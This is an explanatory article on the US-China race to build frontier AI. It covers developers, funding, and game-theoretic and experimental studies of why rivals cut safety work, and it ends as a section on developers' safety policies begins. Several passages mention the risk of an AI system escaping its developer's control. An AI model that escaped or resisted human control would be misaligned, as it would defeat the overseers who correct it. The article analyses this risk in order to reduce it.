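# The AI race between the United States and China: why developers hurry and what could slow them

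## The two countries, their developers and what a race means

The AI race between the United States and China is a competition to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Companies do most of the building, while both governments treat the result as a matter of national power. The race worries people who work on AI safety because a developer that fears losing has a reason to hurry, which can leave it less time to test and secure its models.

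A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as newer ones appear. A *developer* is a company or institute that trains frontier models or models nearly as capable. *Racing*, in the strict sense, means developing as fast as possible because a rival might otherwise win.

The rivalry took shape over about a decade. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national plan to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, then almost unknown abroad, released models close to the best American ones, and US technology stocks fell sharply. In 2026 China began to require some leading AI staff to get official approval before travelling abroad, and American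 companies raised record sums on the stock market to pay for AI.

### What goes into a frontier model

A developer trains a model by passing enormous quantities of text, code and other material through it. Software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to improve its predictions. Further rounds of training reward the model for solving problems and following instructions. The models a developer can build depend mainly on compute, data, talent and money.

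Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China by the American developer Anthropic, ranks compute first among the technical inputs. It argues that models have improved with added compute for more than a decade, and that better algorithms can't replace it, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to them. It also calls the other technical inputs irrelevant where compute is insufficient. That seems too strong, since by Anthropic's own account Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier with far fewer chips. Anthropic attributes this to their skilled researchers, gaps in the export controls, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other model's abilities. The paper argues for tighter controls,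 which would hold back companies that Anthropic competes with.

A model learns from data such as web pages, books, code and text generated by other models. If its developer keeps the content and sources of that data private, as developers often do, the model has closed training data. Even open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, usually have closed training data. Chinese developers have released many open-weight models, while the American frontier developers mostly sell access to models they keep on their own computers. This difference may be shrinking, since Anthropic sees signs that Chinese developers now hold back their best models too.

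The two sides seem more evenly matched in talent than in any other input. Even Anthropic, which wants to slow Chinese developers down, describes their researchers as world-class.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) counted $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to pay for compute. Because Anthropic has promised about six times what it holds, it needs revenue to grow quickly, which is a reason to release models quickly whatever happens in China. Chinese spending is smaller but still large. The internet companies Tencent and Alibaba together put about 120 billion yuan (roughly $17 billion) into AI in a single quarter of 2026, according to *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

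### The main developers in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make up most of the American AI frontier, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), a commentary that compares the two countries' AI industries.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It is now a public benefit corporation, though a nonprofit still technically controls it (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. Such companies pledge to balance their shareholders' interests against the public good, but it is uncertain how much the pledge restrains them. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps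 of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when serving the public would hurt the company. A company would face that test if it slowed down for safety while a rival sped up.

The two companies have also taken different approaches to raising money. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). In June, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing, but by September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the plan on hold for the year, citing safety, according to Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026). Google, the third of the leaders, has long been listed and can pay for AI out of its search and advertising business.

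xAI, which Elon Musk founded, ranks behind these three, as do the large technology companies Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, which train models alongside their main businesses. Musk's rocket company SpaceX has pitched itself to investors as an AI-focused space company. It raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

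The Chinese field is wider, and its companies have more unusual origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu or Knowledge Atlas, is a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing. It has listed its shares in Hong Kong, as has the start-up MiniMax. Moonshot AI, the start-up that makes the Kimi models, still relies on private investors, and StepFun and Baichuan are smaller companies with their own models. The internet companies Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance also develop models; Baidu is known for its search engine and ByteDance, outside China, for TikTok. Huawei also makes chips and telecoms equipment, Xiaomi makes phones and many other products, and iFlytek and SenseTime first became known for speech and image recognition respectively. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0,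 a model it trained entirely on Chinese chips.

Gul concludes that dozens of Chinese companies can build competitive models, so China would stay near the frontier even if one or two of them fell behind. The conclusion is plausible, but some of the evidence is indirect. Xiaomi's and Meituan's models rank high by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, but customers there may choose a model because it is cheap. ByteDance's most admired system, Seedance, generates video, whereas general-purpose models compete on reasoning and programming.

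A shortage of money could also reduce the number of Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot together had yearly revenue of about $2 billion in August 2026, by Huxiu's estimate, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese companies make up the difference with investors' money. DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan (some $7 billion) in its first outside funding round and was seeking the same amount again, while Moonshot raised around $7.5 billion during the year. If their revenue does not grow, later rounds will be harder to raise, and the companies with a profitable parent business will be the most likely to survive.

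### Two states, many competitors

Only the United States and China have well-funded developers near the frontier, which makes the race bipolar among states, but several developers compete inside each country, so it is also multipolar among developers. A good deal of confusion comes from describing the race only as bipolar.

A company's nearest rival is often in the same country. When OpenAI filed its paperwork in June, the market analyst Nate Elliott told O'Brien that the company appeared to be losing its early lead with consumers and businesses to Google and Anthropic. He did not mention any Chinese company. Gul finds that companies in China compete with one another as fiercely as they do with foreign companies. A developer with close rivals at home cannot take more time just because it is ahead of the other country. As Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October 2026 filing, the company was willing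 to slow down as part of an industry-wide effort but not alone, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI.

The alternative is unipolar development, in which one project is so far ahead, or has such complete legal control of the field, that nobody else can compete with it. The project could belong to one country. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a government programme to reach human-level AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a programme could combine American development into a single project, though the race with China would go on. The project could also be international, as in proposals to place advanced AI research under a worldwide monopoly. A unipolar project has no competitor to hurry it, and only one organisation has to decide to stop. But that organisation also holds all the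 power, and nobody outside it can build a second system to check the first.

The *leader* is the country or company with the more capable models, and the *follower* is the one behind it. The *lead* is the number of months since the leader had the follower's present capability. If a Chinese developer's best model in December matches what an American developer had in May, the American lead is seven months. *Catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped now, and it can differ greatly from the lead. A follower that learns from the leader's products might close a seven-month gap in four months, while one that is short of chips might need more than a year. A leader considering a pause needs to know the catch-up time, but nobody can observe it directly.

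### Three things called a race

Politicians, companies and scholars use "race" to mean a contest with a winner, a competition that never ends, or a military build-up. The reasons to hurry differ in each case.

President Donald Trump summed up the winner-takes-all view: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the line and sets out the reasoning that could support it. AI that can do the work of AI researchers helps to build a better successor, which then does the same work faster. The cycle might accelerate until it produces superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. (Since September 2026 the White House has used "super intelligence" more loosely, for AI in general.) The first country to build it might gain a decisive advantage, one its rivals could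 not counter. If so, second place is worth almost nothing and a delay of weeks could lose the race, so a developer close to superintelligence has reason to accept dangers it would otherwise refuse. But the advantage is far from certain. Some analysts expect spies to pass the technology to the other side before the winner could exploit it, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

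Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Its paper describes "an ongoing contest for advantage" on four fronts: building the most capable models, putting them to use at home, selling them abroad, and keeping society stable while the economy changes. On this view, a developer delayed by a month loses some customers and influence but can win them back.

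The paper departs from this picture in places. It calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, argues that an advantage in compute compounds over time, and urges the United States to secure its lead before the chance passes. That looks rather like a contest with a winner. Anthropic also accepts that companies may hurry even without a finish line. When American and Chinese developers are neck and neck, it expects them to release products faster and skip prudent testing, and it expects governments to hesitate over safety rules for fear of falling behind.

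In a military arms race, states build weapons because they fear each other's weapons. Each side's effort to protect itself makes the other less safe, which international relations scholars call the security dilemma. Governments buy the weapons, and fear of attack drives them more than hope of profit. Sometimes a state can decide that it has enough weapons. For example, a nuclear force that would survive a first strike deters even an attacker with more warheads.

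Frontier AI fits this pattern only in part. Armed forces do buy it, and Anthropic reports that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. But Rendall and colleagues point out that officials cannot count AI capability as they count planes or missiles, which makes it hard for either side to know when it has enough. A deeper difference is that an AI system, unlike a warhead, could escape its developer's control and harm the winner of the race as well as the loser.

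These distinctions affect what a government will agree to. An official who expects a single winner sees a pause as surrender unless the rival stops at the same time, while one who expects decades of competition can weigh the benefits of a pause against the progress lost.

The two countries may not be in the same race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they warn that American talk of a race could provoke a real one. Gul also finds China more concerned with practical uses of AI. But Chinese companies may be changing faster than official policy. Huxiu describes them as moving from following others to competing at the frontier, with DeepSeek and Z.ai both building gigawatt-scale data centres (a gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear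 reactor).

### What people fear, and the terms for slowing down

Critics of racing warn most often of three harms. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system because its developer rushed the work needed to keep it safe. Another is war between the two countries, which could start if one attacked to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage, or misjudged its own strength in a crisis. The third is concentration of power, since a ruler with highly capable AI would no longer need the cooperation of the many people who now carry out surveillance and repression. Anthropic raises this concern about the Chinese Communist Party, while Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in the United States.

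*Pacing* means deliberately developing more slowly so that safety work can keep up. It is meant to reduce the *hazard*, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard is 1% a month and the work takes a year, the total chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. If a developer halves the hazard to 0.5% a month but takes two years over the same work, the total is 1 − 0.995²⁴, which is also about 11%. Pacing therefore lowers the total risk only if it reduces the hazard by a larger factor than it increases the time.

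A developer that slows down alone may also lose its lead, so many proposals involve an agreement between rivals. Such an agreement needs *verification*, a way to check that each party is keeping it without trusting its word. The main worry is a *secret advance*, hidden development that breaks an agreement to pause. Inspectors would have to watch dozens of companies in China as well as the handful at the American frontier.

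## Why fear of losing makes a developer take more risk

The argument that rivalry makes AI more dangerous rests on the claim that developers who would prefer to be careful hurry because they expect their rivals to hurry. Economists and philosophers have examined this claim using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models leave out almost everything about real companies and governments, so they cannot predict what either will do. But they show which assumptions the claim needs and when it fails.

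Most of the models are solved for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable, but it isn't necessarily good for anyone.

### The prisoner's dilemma, and when a race stops being one

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray. Yet they would both have done better if they had both kept silent. People who think the AI race is unavoidable often reason the same way. They argue that if China holds back, the United States gains by racing, and if China races, the United States has to race too.

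*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper by three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, turns this reasoning into a game between two countries. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to reach AGI first. The winner receives a payoff A and the loser a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If one or both accelerate, both lose an amount c, which covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great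 powers.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, accelerating is the best choice whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, each country prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it. The game is then a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race.

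For example, suppose that winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that holds back alone has a 25% chance of winning. A country that accelerates alone then gains 0.25 × 8 = 2. The table shows one country's payoffs when the shared cost is below that gain and when it is above it.

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
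| Accelerated | Baseline | 7 | 5 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, a country does better by accelerating whether its rival holds back (7 against 6) or accelerates (5 against 3), so both accelerate and each ends up with 5 instead of 6. When c is 3, a country does better by holding back if its rival holds back.

Even then, racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, because of the assumption that once one country accelerates, both suffer c, so the other's restraint adds no safety. A country therefore needs some confidence that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. With c at 3, it gains 1 by holding back if the rival does the same and loses 2 if the rival races, so restraint is worthwhile only if the rival is at least two-thirds likely to hold back. The confidence it needs equals the gain from accelerating alone divided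 by c, so it falls as the danger grows. If c were 8, a 25% chance would be enough.

An essay on the web forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes a similar case. In its game, if both sides hold back, nobody builds the dangerous system. A side that builds it alone either wins, which is worth W, or causes a doom that harms everyone by D. Mutual restraint is stable, meaning that neither side gains by building alone, once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

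This formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because a rival that also holds back cannot win. The harm of losing does matter in RAND's game, where one country wins even if both go at the baseline pace. A pause therefore means something different in each game. If a pause stops the race, the fear of losing matters only to a country that doubts its rival's restraint, but if it only slows the race, the fear remains even when both sides keep their word.

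Abraham and colleagues also studied a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning returns from ordinary AI products in the meantime. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, each country can keep the other at the baseline pace by threatening to respond to any acceleration by accelerating permanently. The threat works only if both countries earn more before AGI when they both hold back than when they both race. It also deters less when AGI looks close, because little time remains to earn those returns. That suggests an agreement is easier to reach early, although companies with large compute bills may doubt that they would earn more by slowing down.

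RAND's game is weakest in how it treats danger. The harm c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, it falls equally on the two, and both know its size. The countries can also choose between only two speeds, so the game cannot show how much safety a developer would give up.

### How much safety a leader gives up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016, addresses that question with a model in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

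A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards that team. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let m be the margin by which the leader is more capable. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − m. The follower's AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − m, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower expects s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if:

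s − m > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > m/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues give its choice as s = m/e, or complete safety if m/e is 1 or more.

With a margin of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.1, and it would prefer a chance of success of almost 10% to certain defeat. With the same margin and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The follower could overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to it. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

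In this model the follower never overtakes. The leader gives up safety only because of what the follower could do, which means that a close rival adds danger even if it always loses. More rivals usually make the margin smaller. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the formulas in the paper give an average chance of disaster of 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams cuts the chance from 67% to 42%. (Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can take more risk when they know more about one another's capabilities.)

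The model's weak point is its assumption that, when enmity is at its highest, a disaster is no worse for a team than a rival's victory. A team facing certain defeat would then lose nothing more if a disaster happened. This is a strange assumption about a disaster that could kill the team and everyone else, though it may fit a company facing bankruptcy.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this assumption. In their model two states either pause or race towards superintelligence, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. The catastrophe can cost more than victory is worth. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give three ranges:

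- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.
- Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

RAND's game has no equivalent of the last range, because one country's haste endangers both countries no matter which one wins. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a state that pauses might still win, and would then win safely.

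A state that is ahead is more willing to pause, while its rival is less willing. Under the same formulas, a leader that would win 88% of the time at equal speeds pauses even if its rival races, once the harm from a catastrophe is about 1.4 times the value of winning. The follower joins the pause only when the harm reaches about 3.6 times that value. Between those two levels, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. All these figures depend on what governments believe about the danger, and a government that put the chance of catastrophe at 1% would be much harder to persuade to pause.

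### How shared danger can produce restraint without a treaty

Real developers watch their rivals and adjust their speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed.

The model adds a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises at a constant rate, slower than the firms' full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable of the firms' two AI systems is at or below the threshold. Once that system passes it, both firms face the same risk, which may grow as the system gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β.

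Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are both at the threshold advance at the same speed as it does. A firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader chooses whether and when to wait for it.

Which pattern is stable depends on the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the real, possibly rising hazard. If g is the speed of the safety threshold as a fraction of full speed, there are three regions:

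- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of the kind they study has both firms keeping to the threshold for good.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The two cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. When both firms slow down, each gives up the benefit of its own progress but avoids the harm from its rival's, so it loses α − β. If the rival races regardless, the firm suffers that harm anyway, so it loses the full α by slowing down. The danger must therefore be greater for a firm to slow down alone than for it to keep to a joint slowdown.

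One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples sets α at 2, β at 1, the discount rate at 3 and the threshold's speed at half of full speed, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The table uses these settings at three levels of hazard and shows the value to each firm of racing or pacing for ever when both start at the threshold.

| Effective hazard | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
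| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.9, each firm would earn about 16% more if both paced than if both raced, yet racing is still an equilibrium. Pacing can be stable if each firm earns at least as much from it as from racing, but racing will stop only if the hazard is above the higher cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing. It earns 0.340 instead of the 0.345 it would get by racing, because a short period of safety does not make up for losing its lead.

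When the danger is high enough, firms can hold back without a treaty or outside punishment, because a firm that breaks away hurts itself. Suppose that both firms are pacing and one speeds up. It earns more for a while, but it also pushes the most capable model past the threshold and puts its own future profits at risk. Its rival then speeds up to catch it, so the lead may not last. Above the lower cutoff, the firm loses more than it gains by speeding up. Above the higher cutoff, even a leader whose rival always races gains by slowing down for a time.

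*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory study, uses a game that has the same three regions when players must choose in advance to be always safe or always unsafe. All this depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh show, both here and in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), that restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden.

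Faster safety research also changes the incentives, because firms give up less growth by staying at a threshold that rises quickly. If the hazard is constant above the threshold and the threshold moves at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, both cutoffs in the example halve, to 0.25 and 0.5. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is then the only one of the two patterns that is stable.

The model optimistically assumes that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, while real researchers disagree about how dangerous current models are. The starting point is also optimistic, because pacing fails if the firms begin too far above the threshold. Waiting for safety research to catch up would then mean giving up so much growth, while still facing the danger, that they would rather keep racing. If frontier developers are already in that position, high risk alone will not slow them down.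 The assumption that firms care only about lost profits is pessimistic, however, because firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would start pacing at a lower hazard.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Companies have reasons to hurry that are unrelated to beating a rival. Profits are worth more if they come sooner, and a company does not bear all the harm a catastrophe would cause. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives from the contest.

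Three equal developers each decide what share of their compute to put into making models more capable. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each has three reasons to go fast:

- *Discounting*: earlier profits are worth more.
- *The hazard externality*: a catastrophe would wipe out what all three developers have at stake, but each counts only its own loss.
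- *The contest*: a developer that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a prize for commercial leadership. A head start of one year multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

Gan then asks how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole period, before a developer accepts the delay. If a common rule sets one speed for all three in their joint interest, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A racing developer needs a reduction of about 8.3 points, of which 0.25 comes from discounting, 0.5 from the hazard externality and 7.5 from the contest.

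The results are dramatic. Racing developers finish in 18 months, while developers under the common rule take 69.

| Conditions | Compute used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed, including a better chance at the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the chance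 of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

These percentages come from a scenario and do not measure real companies. The 75% and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose to spend half their compute on research, which builds a large role for the contest into the result. The paper's best argument for that role is that discounting and the hazard externality together account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 points. But that argument holds only if developers would race that fast despite so much danger. The model also leaves out the revenue that developers earn from customers during the race.

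The model's implications for policy are more useful than its exact percentages. If every developer has to raise the share of its compute used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the developers respond by racing harder, and their research share rises from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to have little effect on speed. Six American companies signed this voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits in September 2026, and it sets no limit on how fast they develop.

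A developer that slows down alone also achieves little. If it adopts the common rule's slow pace, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. But if every developer published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and all three would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan notes that published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

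Gan, like Armstrong and colleagues, finds that a race is more dangerous with more developers. Gan calculates the chance of catastrophe as 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. If there are enough firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner, presumably because a firm that drops out is still exposed to whatever its rivals build.

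### What changes when the players are states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. RAND's game and the model by Roussel and colleagues represent countries directly. But the countries in these models behave much like companies, each with one decision-maker pursuing one prize.

States may have less to win than in the models. James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI. If so, coming second is less bad than it seems. In the worked example of RAND's game, raising the value of second place from 2 to 7 cuts the gain from accelerating alone from 2 to 0.75. A shared loss of 1 would then be enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. But leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller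 points out in the same volume, and a government that wrongly expects to lose everything will race just as hard.

States can also attack each other, which the developers in these models cannot do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a contest in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the simplest version, both do so, although cooperation would bring them the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons and pre-emptive strikes makes the contest even less stable, while adding the risk of a shared catastrophe can create conditions for cooperation. Once sabotage is possible, the leading country has to worry about appearing too far ahead as well as about falling behind.

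Slowing down might also carry risks. The models include the danger from AI itself but leave out the chance that two governments misjudge each other while the technology is developing. Sarah Kreps considers this period of uncertainty the main danger, and argues that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, and rivals in a hurry have good reasons to be secretive, so Brundage's position seems stronger. Still, a long pause would need good communication between the two governments to avoid the misjudgements that Kreps describes.

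A state isn't a single player either. Roussel and colleagues point out that a four-year election cycle can reward an American president for short-term decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the race, has two identical players and lists as a limitation that private companies and smaller states may be players too. But a government, unlike a developer, can impose one speed limit on every company in the country. That would remove the domestic contest in Gan's model but leave the contest with the other country, which Gan takes up in a separate paper.

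If China does care more about using AI than about building the most advanced models, it might be willing to hold back as long as the United States did. But in RAND's game, racing is always the best response to a rival that races, so both will race even if just one government believes that the winner takes everything.

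## Evidence from experiments and from developers' conduct

The models in the previous section show how competition could lead careful developers to take more risk, but not whether it does. Nobody can run the ideal test, which would compare the same developer with and without a close rival, so the evidence is less direct. On the whole, it is also weaker than public discussion of the race suggests.

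### An experiment with paid players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a technological race. Every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last.

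Unsafe development also paid better in every round. Players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. But most of the money was in the prize of 100 points, worth £2, for the player who had gone furthest by the end. Tied players split it.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a "setback" from Unsafe development, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 90% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 45% chance of losing everything.

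Before collecting data, the researchers registered their main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a player's general willingness to gamble, measured separately, to predict Unsafe choices. Both predictions failed. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that behaviour did not match their original model.

| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Unsafe choices | Players from South Africa |
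|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 43% |

The 10% group looks more reckless, but it played later and had a different mix of nationalities. The difference in recklessness was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex, attitude to risk and the influence paired players have on each other.

The rules of the game may explain why a higher risk made so little difference. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright and can expect about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60%, and still about 99 when it is 90%.

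The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses, which the researchers devised after their predictions had failed. These analyses covered 2,888 choices that 338 players made from the second round on. The clearest pattern is that players responded to their rivals. If a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This effect was significant in all the main regressions that tested it, but narrowly missed significance in the type of model the researchers had originally planned to use.

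The evidence about falling behind is weaker, and the paper's title claims more than the data support. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this effect met the conventional threshold for significance (p < 0.05) in only one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048 in one and 0.113 in the other). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those in front slightly more likely to choose it again.

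The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group that developed the same technology without a rival. Earlier experiments on contests come closer to testing it. In studies that Fernández Domingos and Han cite, people often took bigger gambles when their chance of winning was low or when the winner took more of the prize, though the results varied with the rules and the participants.

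These players were in a very different position from a company. They were individuals playing for a few pounds over about 20 minutes, and they could see every move their rival made. A company has staff who may object, a reputation to protect and regulators to satisfy, and it often knows little about how carefully its rivals test their models. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who caused it, whereas the danger in the AI race is partly shared. At most, the experiment suggests that people tend to answer a rival's recklessness with their own. It provides no basis for estimating how large that effect would be in a company.

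### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The leading American developers publish policies describing the dangers they test for and the safeguards they will apply. Some of these policies make the safeguards depend on what other companies do, which shows that developers consider their rivals when deciding how careful to be.

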